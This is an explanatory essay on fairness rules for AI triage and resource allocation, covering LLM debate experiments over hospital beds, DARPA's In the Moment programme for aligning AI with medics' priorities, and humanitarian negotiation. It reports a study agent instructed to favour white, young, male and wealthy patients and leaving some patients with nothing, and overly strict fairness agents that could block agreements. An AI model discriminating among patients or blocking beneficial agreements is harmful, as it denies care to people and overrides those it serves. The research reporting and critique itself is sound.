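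The rule can also depend on who has the power to make it. A German federal law made short-term survival the only criterion for intensive care in a pandemic shortage and barred the use of age, gender or disability, according to osna.fm. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in an order published in November 2025, finding that it violated health workers' occupational freedom (Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025)). Germany's federal and state disability commissioners explain in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the federal parliament had no power to make the rule and that the court did not consider whether it was a good one. An agent following the law would have needed new instructions, possibly different ones in each state.

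### A rule that changes in a crisis

Echenique and colleagues built a mathematical model of the switch from helping the weakest to saving the most. Patients are either weak or strong, and a ventilator multiplies everyone's chance of survival by the same factor. In one of their examples, a weak patient has a 10% chance without a ventilator, a strong one has 50%, and a ventilator doubles both. With a single ventilator and one patient of each type, the choices are:

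| Ventilator goes to | Weak patient's chance | Strong patient's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak patient | 20% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Strong patient | 10% | 100% | 1.1 |

A utilitarian planner maximises the expected number of survivors, so it treats the strong patient. A Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, does the best possible for the worst-off person, so it treats the weak patient.

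A hospital might follow a Rawlsian rule in normal times and a utilitarian rule whenever welfare falls below a threshold, but software that rechecked which rule applied after every decision could keep switching between them. Suppose the threshold is a 40% chance of survival. The utilitarian choice gives patients an average chance of 55%, so the software returns to the Rawlsian rule. The Rawlsian choice gives the worst-off patient a 20% chance, so the software switches back to the utilitarian rule.

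Echenique and colleagues avoid this by blending the two principles. In the simplest version, welfare v is

v = (1 − v) × m + v × w

where m is the average survival chance and w is the worst-off patient's chance. The higher the welfare, the more weight the worst-off patient gets. Solving for v gives m / (1 + m − w). In the example, treating the strong patient gives 0.38 and treating the weak one gives 0.30, so the strong patient gets the ventilator.

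In a large population, which patients come first depends on how scarce ventilators are. With the same survival chances and enough ventilators for half the patients, weak patients come first only if they make up less than about 19% of the total. With enough for 90% of patients, the limit rises to about 79%. If there are fewer ventilators than weak patients, strong patients always come first. At least one weak patient then goes untreated under any policy, so the worst-off patient's chance of survival stays at 10%, and helping the other weak patients earns no extra credit in the formula.

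The formula puts less weight on the worst-off as welfare falls by assumption, so the model doesn't prove that hospitals should do this. Echenique and colleagues also analyse the reverse, which could suit the start of a pandemic, when vaccinating the most vulnerable first may make sense. The model still helps identify what a hospital would have to specify before an agent could follow such a policy, including how to measure welfare and how quickly to shift the weight.

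### Eight patients and three intensive-care beds

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used fixed principles in an experiment where two LLM agents argued over who should get what in an invented hospital. Each case had eight patients, described by their illness, needs, chance of survival, age, gender, race, wealth and citizenship. In each of three rounds, both agents proposed and justified a complete allocation, and each could criticise the other's. Both then submitted a final proposal.

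Agent A received passages from a philosophy book that matched its assigned principle, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Its partner was either neutral, with no assigned principle, or biased, with instructions to favour white, young, male and wealthy patients over those with greater clinical need. The agents held 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 patient groups, six principles and two kinds of partner. They ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

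In the paper's sample group, five patients need intensive care and the hospital has three beds.

| Patient | Condition and age | Needs | Score without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trauma, 56 | Bed, ventilator, nursing | 0.67 |
| 3 | Cancer, 78 | Bed, surgery, medicine A, nursing | 0.75 |
| 4 | Rare disease, 52 | Bed, medicine B, nursing | 0.67 |
| 6 | Respiratory failure, 41 | Bed, ventilator, medicine A, nursing | 0.75 |
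| 7 | Infectious disease, 83 | Bed, medicine B, nursing | 0.67 |

The last column uses the experiment's need-satisfaction score, which is the fraction of needed resources that a patient receives. If patient 1 gets a ventilator and nursing but no bed, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. The hospital has exactly enough ventilators and surgery slots, and it can divide the medicines and nursing hours so everyone gets some. The only real conflict is over which two patients go without a bed.

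Chaki and colleagues judge allocations with several measures built mostly on this score. If sᵢ is patient i's score and pᵢ is the patient's chance of survival with adequate care, the two main ones are:

- Utilitarian measure: the sum of pᵢ × sᵢ over all patients
- Worst-off measure: the lowest sᵢ of any patient

Suppose patients 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 have survival chances of 90%, 20%, 60%, 80% and 30%. These figures are invented. Each measure then prefers a different plan:

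| Beds go to | Utilitarian measure, these five patients | Worst-off measure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1, 4 and 6 | 2.65 | 0.67 |
| Patients 1, 4 and 7 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

Under the worst-off measure, the last bed goes to patient 7, with a 30% chance, instead of patient 6, who can't breathe properly and has an 80% chance. This happens only because patient 6 has a longer list of needs, so missing one lowers his score by a quarter instead of a third. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that he will die without the bed, whatever else he receives.

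### Agents that missed their own targets

The next table shows agent A's average results with a neutral partner. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in nursing hours and is 0 when every patient gets the same number. A prioritarian agent gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people, and an agent following care ethics gives extra weight to benefits for dependent and vulnerable people. The published results do not include libertarianism, the sixth principle.

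| Agent A's principle | Utilitarian measure (higher is better) | Worst-off measure (higher is better) | Gini coefficient (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.504 | 0.268 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.673 | 0.264 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.743 | 0.227 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

The prioritarian agent outperformed the utilitarian agent on the utilitarian measure and the Rawlsian agent on the worst-off measure. The egalitarian agent came only third on equality. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in tendency to help the disadvantaged. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports a related tendency for LLMs to put equal distribution ahead of patient benefit.

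The experiment's design may explain much of this, however, because any amount above zero counts as a need met. In one final proposal, a 90-year-old with pneumonia or sepsis gets two hours of nursing, which counts as much as the twelve hours another patient gets. An agent that gives everyone a little therefore scores well on nearly everything, while a utilitarian agent gains nothing by concentrating care on the patients it could save.

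The utilitarian agent may also have received the wrong advice. In the last round of the one utilitarian debate that the paper presents in detail, the software searched the agent's reading for passages on "relational care" and "worst-off protection". The paper also defines the survival labels that the agents saw in two contradictory ways. "Acute" means the lowest chance of survival in one definition and the highest in the other, so a utilitarian agent could easily have favoured the wrong patients.

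### Did debate make the proposals fairer?

Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness emerges from the exchange, and that the agents' final joint allocation can meet standards that neither agent would have met alone. Their main evidence comes from debates in which agent A was Rawlsian.

| Partner | Agent A's worst-off score | Partner's worst-off score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.668 | 0.371 |
| Biased | 0.593 | 0.061 |

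The biased agent's average score of 0.061 is extremely low. No patient in the sample group has more than four needs, so anyone who gets something they need scores at least 0.25. If the other groups were similar, the biased agent's last proposal left at least one patient with nothing they needed in three-quarters or more of the debates. Agent A also did worse against this partner, which Chaki and colleagues interpret as a compromise Agent A made while trying to correct the biased agent.

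These scores are for two separate proposals, and the results include no score for a joint allocation. They also include no first-round averages, so they don't show whether the debate improved the proposals overall. In the one case with scores from before and after, the worst-off score fell from 0.50 in agent A's first proposal to 0.25 at the end. Both final plans used more of medicine A than the hospital had, 50 and 53 units from a stock of 45. Chaki and colleagues call this a negative example. They excluded such plans from their statistical tests, so the tests don't show how often a debate ends in an unworkable plan.

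There is better evidence that agent A influenced its partner. With the same instructions and patient groups, the biased agent's average worst-off score was 0.061 against a Rawlsian opponent and 0.503 against a prioritarian one. In one debate, it first gave four patients nothing and later allowed them small amounts of medicine and nursing, but no surgery. That concession would raise the score of a patient with patient 3's needs from 0 to 0.5 without providing either the operation or the bed. Chaki and colleagues describe the main benefit as "damage containment".

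A proper test of debate would compare its outcome with what agent A would have decided alone. A hospital that knew one of its agents was biased would switch it off, so debate is useful mainly against bias that nobody has noticed. The hospital could also withhold race, wealth and citizenship from both agents. An agent might still guess them from other details, but it would have less information to discriminate on. Withholding wealth would also stop a prioritarian agent from favouring poorer patients, which the guardrail of equal treatment forbids.

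### Where Arrow's theorem applies

The paper's title refers to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The problem behind it appears when three doctors rank three plans:

- First doctor: X, then Y, then Z
- Second doctor: Y, then Z, then X
- Third doctor: Z, then X, then Y

Two of the three doctors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and whichever plan the hospital picks, most of its doctors would prefer another. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can always give a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers X to Y whenever everyone in it does, that the group's order of X and Y depends only on how its members order those two, and that no single member always gets their way.

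Chaki and colleagues argue that Arrow's theorem makes the agents' failure to converge on a fair outcome unavoidable. But the theorem concerns rankings, which don't show how much better one plan is than another. Arrow thought comparing different people's welfare had no meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, while later economists such as Amartya Sen argued for using comparable measures. The need-satisfaction scores can be compared across patients, so adding them up puts every plan in a consistent order without letting any single patient dictate the result.

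The theorem would apply if the hospital had only the agents' rankings of whole plans and wanted one rule to settle every possible disagreement. Even then, two agents could agree about a particular group of patients. The agents in this experiment disagreed because they had different instructions, and a hospital could give them the same ones.

### If the agents still disagree

In the paper's biased debate, the agents still disagreed widely after the third round. A real hospital would need a way to settle such a case, and several obvious methods work badly. Averaging the plans fails if one gives the last bed to patient 6 and the other gives it to patient 7, because a bed can't be split. Letting one agent make the final decision gives it little reason to compromise. Similarly, in the price negotiations, the seller or buyer who made the final offer took most of the surplus. Waiting for agreement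 lets a biased agent delay treatment by refusing to agree.

A written triage rule that takes effect unless a doctor decides otherwise would be safer. The doctor could then focus on the patients the agents disagree about. If the agents agree on two beds and dispute the third, the doctor can spend the available minutes on patients 6 and 7. Agreement doesn't show that a plan is right, though. In the detailed debate, both agents allocated more of the same medicine than was available, and neither corrected the error.

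### Ranking the same patients twice

Agents can't apply any of these principles reliably if their judgements of individual patients keep changing. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the records of 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. LLMs compared the patients two at a time, and a program turned the answers into a ranking.

The researchers looked for two kinds of inconsistency. A model might put patient A before B, B before C and C before A, the same circle that the three doctors produced. The coefficient of consistency is 1 if there are no such circles and 0 if there are as many as possible. A model might also rank the patients differently the next time. Kendall's τ, which measures this, is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order.

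| Model | Coefficient of consistency | Groups of three that form a circle | Kendall's τ between two runs | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 | 5.1% |

The percentages are calculated from the published scores. A model that answered at random would produce circles in 25% of groups, so all three models did much better than chance. But about one in nineteen pairs of patients changed order between runs. If such a pair is competing for the last bed, who gets it depends on which run the hospital used. Some of this variation arises because each run compared a different random 40% of the pairs.

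Pokharel and colleagues stress that no model was best on both measures. But the models' τ scores for these patients are within 0.003 of each other, so Llama's clear advantage in avoiding circles matters more. All three models are small, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

A hospital can easily check its model's consistency by having it compare every pair among 30 patients, which takes 435 comparisons. If the answers contain many circles (A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A), more comparisons won't help. If there are few circles but the ranking changes from run to run, more comparisons should make it steadier. Neither the number of circles nor the stability between runs can show that the ranking is right, since a model that ranked patients alphabetically would pass both checks.

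### How people judge the same cases

Consistent agents could still apply a standard of fairness that the people they represent would reject. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs the questions that 150 people had answered about dividing ten items among four pirates. Some questions asked whether the respondent's own share was acceptable, and others asked whether the respondent would rather swap. The main models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, did so 61% of the time, less often than a much smaller model. People also disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all.

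The models were usually stricter than the people. In one comparison, every division gave the respondent at least a quarter of the total value or met a slightly looser standard. When respondents could see everyone's share, people accepted 86% of these divisions and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%.

Strictness can do harm when individual items can't be split. If two hospitals must share three ventilators from a depot, one has to get two. An agent that insists that neither hospital envy the other's share would reject both options, even if its own hospital would gladly take one ventilator today. Han and colleagues warn that such an agent could block agreements that would leave everyone better off. But they did not test divisions based on need, and people might become stricter when lives are at stake.

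*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that models can share people's moral judgements and still make different choices. In the study, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. People and LLMs gave nearly the same average rating for whether such a patient is responsible for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9.4% of answers from models that reasoned at length and 24.7% from models that didn't. Most models nearly always chose at random.

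The models' random choices were consistent with their view that allocation based on past behaviour is unfair. They rated its unfairness at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 3.9. Most of the models that blamed the patient but chose at random acknowledged the patient's responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Random selection is also a defensible way to choose between patients with the same prospects, and *Beyond Individual Triage* suggests it for ventilators when regions have similar unmet need.

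A hospital should therefore not treat every difference from public opinion as an error, but it should decide for itself whether a patient's past behaviour counts. It could write a rule, or it could match an AI to a chosen medic's priorities, as DARPA has tried to do. Otherwise the outcome depends on which model the hospital uses. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the history, while GPT-5.4-mini gave it to the other patient in about a fifth of trials. A hospital that replaced one model with the other would change its policy on smokers without deciding to.

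## DARPA's test of when medics would delegate triage

DARPA's In the Moment programme tests whether medics would delegate triage to an AI that shares their priorities. It covers decisions where experts disagree and no answer is clearly correct. In announcing the programme, DARPA (2022) gave the example of two experienced military leaders who might choose differently in the same battlefield situation.

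The programme's researchers measure alignment, meaning how closely an AI's choices match a particular person's priorities, because they can't score an AI on accuracy when experts disagree on the right answer. They then check whether closer alignment makes that person more willing to delegate. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) equates trust with this willingness, so under its definition a medic can trust an AI that makes bad decisions.

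### Four attributes and three AIs

The programme's evaluation team tested the idea on military medical staff. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes four attributes on which medics differ. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Attribute | What it measures | What a high scorer might do |
|---|---|---|
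| Merit focus | How much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects their priority | Treat the victim of an attack before the attacker |
| Affiliation focus | How much priority goes to patients connected to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How much the medic puts their own safety first | Pull back from a patient under fire |
| Search or stay | How much the medic favours looking for more patients over treating the current one | Leave a stable patient to search a building |

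The team recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Each participant first made choices in a set of hard triage scenarios, which the researchers used to score the participant on each attribute. The researchers then picked two targets, or sets of scores for an AI to imitate. One was the closest available match to the participant's scores and the other was the furthest from them.

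Each participant next reviewed triage decisions made by three AIs. The aligned AI followed the closest target, the misaligned AI followed the furthest, and the baseline AI had no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each AI and had to say whether they would rather delegate to the aligned AI or the baseline.

Getting a reliable score from a few answers is difficult. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain how one of the programme's contractors approached this problem in earlier tests. Those tests covered two other attributes: how much priority a medic gives to saving the most lives, and how much to patients' later quality of life. A typical question described two casualties and offered five courses of action.

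Cohn and colleagues represent each person's answers as a probability distribution instead of an average. Suppose one medic always chooses a middle course, while another chooses each extreme half the time. Both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an AI that copied the first would be a poor match for the second. When the targets were averages, even AIs built to match a target perfectly typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for alignment. Distributions separated good matches from bad ones more clearly but require more data. The researchers estimated that they needed 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, and in one test they had about 12 for each attribute.

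### How to steer an LLM towards a target

The simplest way to give an LLM a medic's priorities is to describe them in its instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tried this with 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. For each attribute, they wrote one prompt describing a person who scores high on it and another describing one who scores low.

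They improved the results with a form of voting. The model answers five times with the prompt for the target and five times with the opposite prompt, and each answer to the opposite prompt counts as a vote against that option. Suppose the target is high fairness:

| Option | Votes with the high-fairness prompt | Votes with the low-fairness prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patient X | 3 | 4 | −1 |
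| Treat patient Y | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The system chooses patient Y, although the model picked X more often than Y when told to be fair. The model picked X even more often when told to be unfair, so its preference for X probably had little to do with fairness.

Llama 2 13B, steered with this method, chose the option that matched the target in 83% of cases for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% when it had no target. Falcon 7B stayed below 50% for both high and low targets. These models date from 2023, and McVay and colleagues report that steering also works with newer models such as DeepSeek's.

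In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who worked outside the programme, report frequent errors in how the 62 scenarios matched choices to attributes. They corrected the scenarios and expanded the set to 200. With their method, GPT-4o fitted high targets in 90.5% of cases but low targets in only 68%. An AI steered this way would copy some medics much more faithfully than others, so a medic would need to know how well it copies medics like her before delegating to it.

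Kitware, the company behind the first method, later stopped asking the LLM to choose at all. In the version that Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, the LLM only judges how strongly each option expresses each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. It sees five similar examples with known scores and has to write a reason before giving its own. A formula then selects the option whose scores are closest to the target. With merit and affiliation as the attributes, the distance is

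√((m − m\*)² + (a − a\*)²)

where m and a are the option's scores and m\* and a\* are the target's.

Suppose a drunk driver from the medic's own unit has hit a pedestrian, and both are injured. Medic 1 has a target of 0.8 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, while medic 2 has 0.4 and 0.7. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from medic 1 | Distance from medic 2 |
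|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Treat the pedestrian first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The AI treats the pedestrian first for medic 1 and the driver first for medic 2. Anyone can check the scores and repeat the calculation, which is harder when an LLM makes the choice directly. But the formula has no term for how badly either person is hurt. A designer would have to add medical urgency as another attribute or, more safely, apply it as a rule before the formula runs.

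Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions and chatbot answers, not on patients. Kitware reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that it used the same approach for triage.

### What the medics preferred

McVay and colleagues analysed the answers of up to 64 participants and found that alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI imitated a single attribute and 0.23 when it imitated several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. If both measures followed a bell curve, the better-aligned of two randomly chosen AIs would get the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers included a deliberately mismatched AI, which widened the range of alignment, so the correlation would probably be smaller among the AIs that a hospital would seriously consider.

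The effect was much larger when participants chose directly, picking the aligned AI over the baseline 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a preference can be very common even when it is slight. For example, one medic might rate their trust in the aligned AI at 4.2 out of 5 and the baseline at 4.0, while a more sceptical colleague rates them at 2.2 and 2.0. Most of the variation in these ratings comes from how sceptical each medic is, but both would choose the aligned AI.

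Other tests in the programme had mixed results. In one, 263 civilians without medical training compared an AI's choices with their own. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues counted the AI as aligned if it made the same choice the participant had made in a similar case (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025).

| Test | What the AI had to match | Link between alignment and trust |
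|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, dry run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics | Priority for saving lives and for quality of life | No significant link for either |
| Cohn and colleagues, follow-up | The same two attributes | Link for saving lives, weak or inconsistent results for quality of life |
| Cohn and colleagues, follow-up after rescoring | The same two attributes | Link for both |
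| Smith and colleagues, 263 civilians | The participant's choice in a similar case | Correlations of 0.15 and 0.22 in two samples |
| McVay and colleagues, up to 64 military medical staff | Merit, affiliation, personal safety, search or stay | Correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 |

The rescored result warrants caution because Cohn and colleagues developed the new scoring method after the old one had given weak results for quality of life, then applied it to the same data. Researchers who try several methods can find a link by chance, so it would be a stronger test to choose the scoring method in advance and use new participants. McVay and colleagues' results give some independent support because they cover four different attributes.

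Smith and colleagues also tested whether an AI gains trust by explaining its choices. People who got no explanation tended to trust the AI less, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The researchers suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI, although their statistical test of that combination found no significant effect.

A British trial used the programme's methods in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, announced the trial in March 2026 in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which gave no results.

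### Do medics act as they answered?

A medic might make different decisions among screaming patients than when answering questions at a desk. If so, an AI that copied the answers given at the desk would have the wrong priorities. DARPA's *In the Moment* lists immersive virtual reality among the programme's methods because it can reproduce some of the pressure of real decisions.

McVay and colleagues put participants in an open virtual scene where they could move and act more freely. Attribute scores from the earlier assessment predicted behaviour that included the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients for priority and how they responded to a threat. This is good evidence that the assessment measures more than how people tend to answer questions. The researchers do not report how strong the predictions were, so a medic could still often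 act differently from what her profile predicts. The scene also tested how well the assessment measures people, and did not test whether an AI with the same profile would cope with the scene.

### Why copy a medic at all?

An AI without an explicit target still has priorities, as the models in the kidney experiment did. An explicit target at least lets a medic see what she is delegating and reject it, and it gives her superiors a record of the priorities they approved.

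The approach would be most valuable when there are too many patients for the staff. Smith and colleagues describe the mass shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, when one nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds and a small team had to make hundreds of quick decisions with few resources. If an experienced doctor could not reach every patient, an AI with her priorities might make better choices than an exhausted junior colleague or an AI with unknown priorities. Dstl similarly hopes that other staff could use an experienced medic's principles to triage larger groups more quickly.

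Some disagreements also seem suited to personal discretion. If two competent medics differ over when to stop treating one patient and search for others, and neither approach is clearly better, the medic in charge may reasonably want an AI that makes that choice as she would. She may also reasonably want it to follow her judgement on personal safety, since an AI that sends her towards gunfire is deciding how much risk she takes.

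### What the choice between two AIs leaves out

Medics' preference for an aligned AI does not prove that it saves more lives, because people may trust whoever agrees with them, even when they are wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a rational person would weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the range of actions available to it.

For example, one AI might share a medic's priorities exactly but detect internal bleeding in only 70% of cases, while another might have slightly different priorities but detect it in 95%. Among 20 patients with internal bleeding, the first would miss six and the second would miss one. If the medic judged both on written cases that stated every injury, she could not see this difference and might well choose the first. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also finds that delegating every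 kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating one specific kind can be reasonable even when the agent's values differ considerably. A hospital could therefore start with a narrow task in which accuracy matters more than values.

The 85% figure also omits the option many medics might prefer, keeping the decision themselves. Even if 90 out of 100 medics would refuse to delegate to any AI, all 100 could still say which of two AIs they would choose if they had to. In the chip-trading game, few people liked the delegate best. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional as a control, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, but McVay and colleagues report only comparisons between AIs.

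Summaries can easily blur the difference between preferring one AI to another and delegating decisions to AI. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a goal of raising the preference for aligned over baseline AIs from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. Reaching the second goal would be a far greater achievement, and the forced choice cannot measure it.

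In several of the programme's tests, participants didn't know that they were judging an AI. Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether each decision-maker was human, and medics in the British trial found out only after the exercise. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines. But an agency that deploys such a system would have to tell its medics that it was an AI, and those feelings would then matter. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting research on how people feel about delegating to machines. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions, while Candrian and Scherer found in 2022 that people were more willing to delegate to an AI.

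### Merit, unit and the Geneva Conventions

Two of the four attributes conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, published in the Centre for International Law's *1949 Geneva Convention I* (1949), allows only "urgent medical reasons" to determine who is treated first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that nationality is therefore not a valid reason. Two later treaties, the Additional Protocols of 1977, extend the principle to all the wounded and sick, including civilians. They prohibit distinctions "founded on any grounds other than medical ones", as quoted in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The United States has ratified the Geneva Conventions but not these Protocols.

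A medic who treats her own unit's wounded before an enemy soldier with worse injuries violates the Geneva Conventions, and so does one who makes an attacker wait because he started the fight. An AI that faithfully copied either medic would do the same. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration by Kitware's researchers in which a car injures a thief and, less seriously, a person who tried to stop him. The baseline AI treats the thief first. When steered toward a target that rewards moral merit, the AI treats the other person first because of that person's "moral merit". The Conventions do not apply to a street crime, but the same choice between wounded soldiers would violate them.

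Even when two patients have equal medical need, choosing a comrade would be a distinction on non-medical grounds, and a medic could break the tie by drawing lots. Defenders could reply that the tests are meant for such ties, and Dstl does describe affiliation as a preference between patients with comparable injuries. Measuring these preferences can still be useful, because commanders could learn which medics need training on the rule, but copying them into an AI is much harder to justify.

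Cohn and colleagues warn that an AI aligned with a medic who cares strongly about quality of life could give less priority to patients with severe disabilities, and they argue that official doctrine should limit any personalisation. For triage in war, such a limit would rule out aligning the AI with a medic's views on merit and affiliation. The AI could still imitate her approach to searching and to her own safety, but no one has shown that medics would still prefer it as strongly.

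The rule does not cover floods or earthquakes outside armed conflict. A hospital responding to one would have to rely on its own law and ethics. An AI that favours certain groups would raise the same objections there as the biased agent in the hospital debates.

### Patients have no say

The patients did not choose the medic whose values the AI copies. They rarely choose the human medic who reaches them first either, but that medic can treat only a limited number of people. An AI with one medic's profile could rank patients in twenty field hospitals at once, making her personal preferences the policy in all of them. If twenty different medics ranked the patients instead, their preferences might partly cancel out.

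People may also judge a death differently if software made the decision. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes, in discussing DARPA's work, that many families want to know that the person responsible feels regret or did their best. A medic who delegates could still answer to the family for that choice if she approved the target and knew its limits.

McVay and colleagues also mention using AI to support patients by taking account of how they live and what they want from treatment. This would fit the method better in one respect, since the patient whose values the AI copies would also bear the consequences. A patient could have strong views on whether to accept a risky operation, but her preferences couldn't determine who got the last intensive-care bed, because each patient would presumably want it.

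### From triage to cyber defence

The programme's second phase was originally meant to move from small military units to mass-casualty events, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Kitware says the second phase, which began in April 2025, instead extends the work to cyber defence and aims for delegation without a human in the decision loop. Turek had earlier said the research would support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that people could override, according to Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence*.

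The new decisions involve trade-offs between keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. During an attack on a hospital network, an AI could disconnect the patient records to stop a thief from copying them, but doctors would be unable to look up allergies and blood types. Security experts could reasonably disagree about when to do that, so the method may transfer well. But during a disaster, the doctors who need the records may have different priorities from the security expert whose profile the AI follows.

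## Aid workers who negotiate access in war zones

In a war zone, medics and food convoys often need permission from whoever controls the road. A militia may decide whether food reaches a camp, and an army unit may decide whether families can leave a besieged town. Aid workers have to persuade these forces, usually from a weak position. They are unarmed, and the other side may care little about the laws they appeal to.

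Five organisations, including the ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières, founded the Centre of Competence on Humanitarian Negotiation in 2016 to help negotiators learn from each other. Its field manual, CCHN (2019), divides the work into building trust with the other side over time and agreeing on the terms and logistics of each operation. The supply agents described earlier did only the latter.

### Getting food into a camp

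In a training case from the manual, an invented organisation called Food Without Borders wants to feed people in a refugee camp whose commander belongs to a local militia. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues adapted the case with an experienced negotiator in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026). In their version, both sides want the food distributed quickly but disagree about how.

| Issue | Food Without Borders | Camp commander |
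|---|---|---|
| Who gets food | People chosen after an independent nutrition survey | People already registered, starting at once |
| Who hands it out | Civilian workers whom the organisation has vetted independently | The camp's guards |
| What the militia gets | Nothing | Rations for its members and their families |

Before meeting him, the negotiator analyses the case with three standard tools:

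- *Island of Agreements.* She lists the facts and principles that both sides accept and those they dispute. In an earlier version of the case, everyone agrees that people are trapped and must not starve. They dispute how many there are, and whether some are armed. She can begin with what they share.
- *Iceberg.* She separates what each side demands from its reasons and the values underneath. In another case, tribal leaders have detained a medical charity's staff because it plans to close a hospital. They demand that it stay open, but they also want jobs for its guards and compensation for the families of guards who were hurt or killed. An offer to those families might free the staff when repeated demands for their release would not.
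- *Red lines and bottom lines.* Her organisation sets the red lines, which she may not cross or change. She sets her own bottom lines, where she pauses because the risks are rising and the benefits shrinking, and may consult her superiors.

A red line is an authority limit, but it can be much harder to apply than a maximum price for masks. The earlier version forbids giving direct help to armed personnel or using food as wages, but it allows food for guards' families if they are in need. The 2026 version forbids transfers to "militia-linked actors", and it is unclear whether that includes a guard's hungry child. A negotiator who is unsure can ask, and so could an agent if it recognised that the rule was unclear.

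The manual recommends starting with issues that require little compromise from either side and leaving the hardest until last. But talks may not follow this plan. One negotiator recalled drinking tea with a counterpart for weeks before he was ready to discuss anything of substance. Gunfire during a meeting can also change what a negotiator will accept, since she may no longer want the local guards in charge of security.

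### What 32 negotiators wanted from AI

*ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI could help people who do this work. The researchers interviewed 14 negotiators about their methods and showed them a video of ChatGPT filling in an Iceberg. Another 18 negotiators then tried two tools in sessions of about an hour. Each spent 20 minutes using ChatGPT to plan a negotiation from an anonymised file on a real case, and 20 minutes on a second case with a prototype that the researchers had built on GPT-4o.

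The prototype took a case file and the names of the parties, then filled in an Island of Agreements and an Iceberg and listed the issues to negotiate, all of which the negotiator could edit. For each issue, the prototype laid out possible outcomes from one side's red line to the other's, but never recommended one. If the negotiator selected an outcome, the prototype produced a table of short- and long-term risks, ways to reduce them, and the risks that would remain. The table covered the safety of field teams, relations with the other side and its leverage, other organisations, local communities and reputation.

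| Uses that negotiators welcomed | Uses that they resisted or ruled out |
|---|---|
| Condensing years of meeting minutes | Entering secret documents or security plans |
| Finding gaps in what they knew | Acting on AI's facts without checking them |
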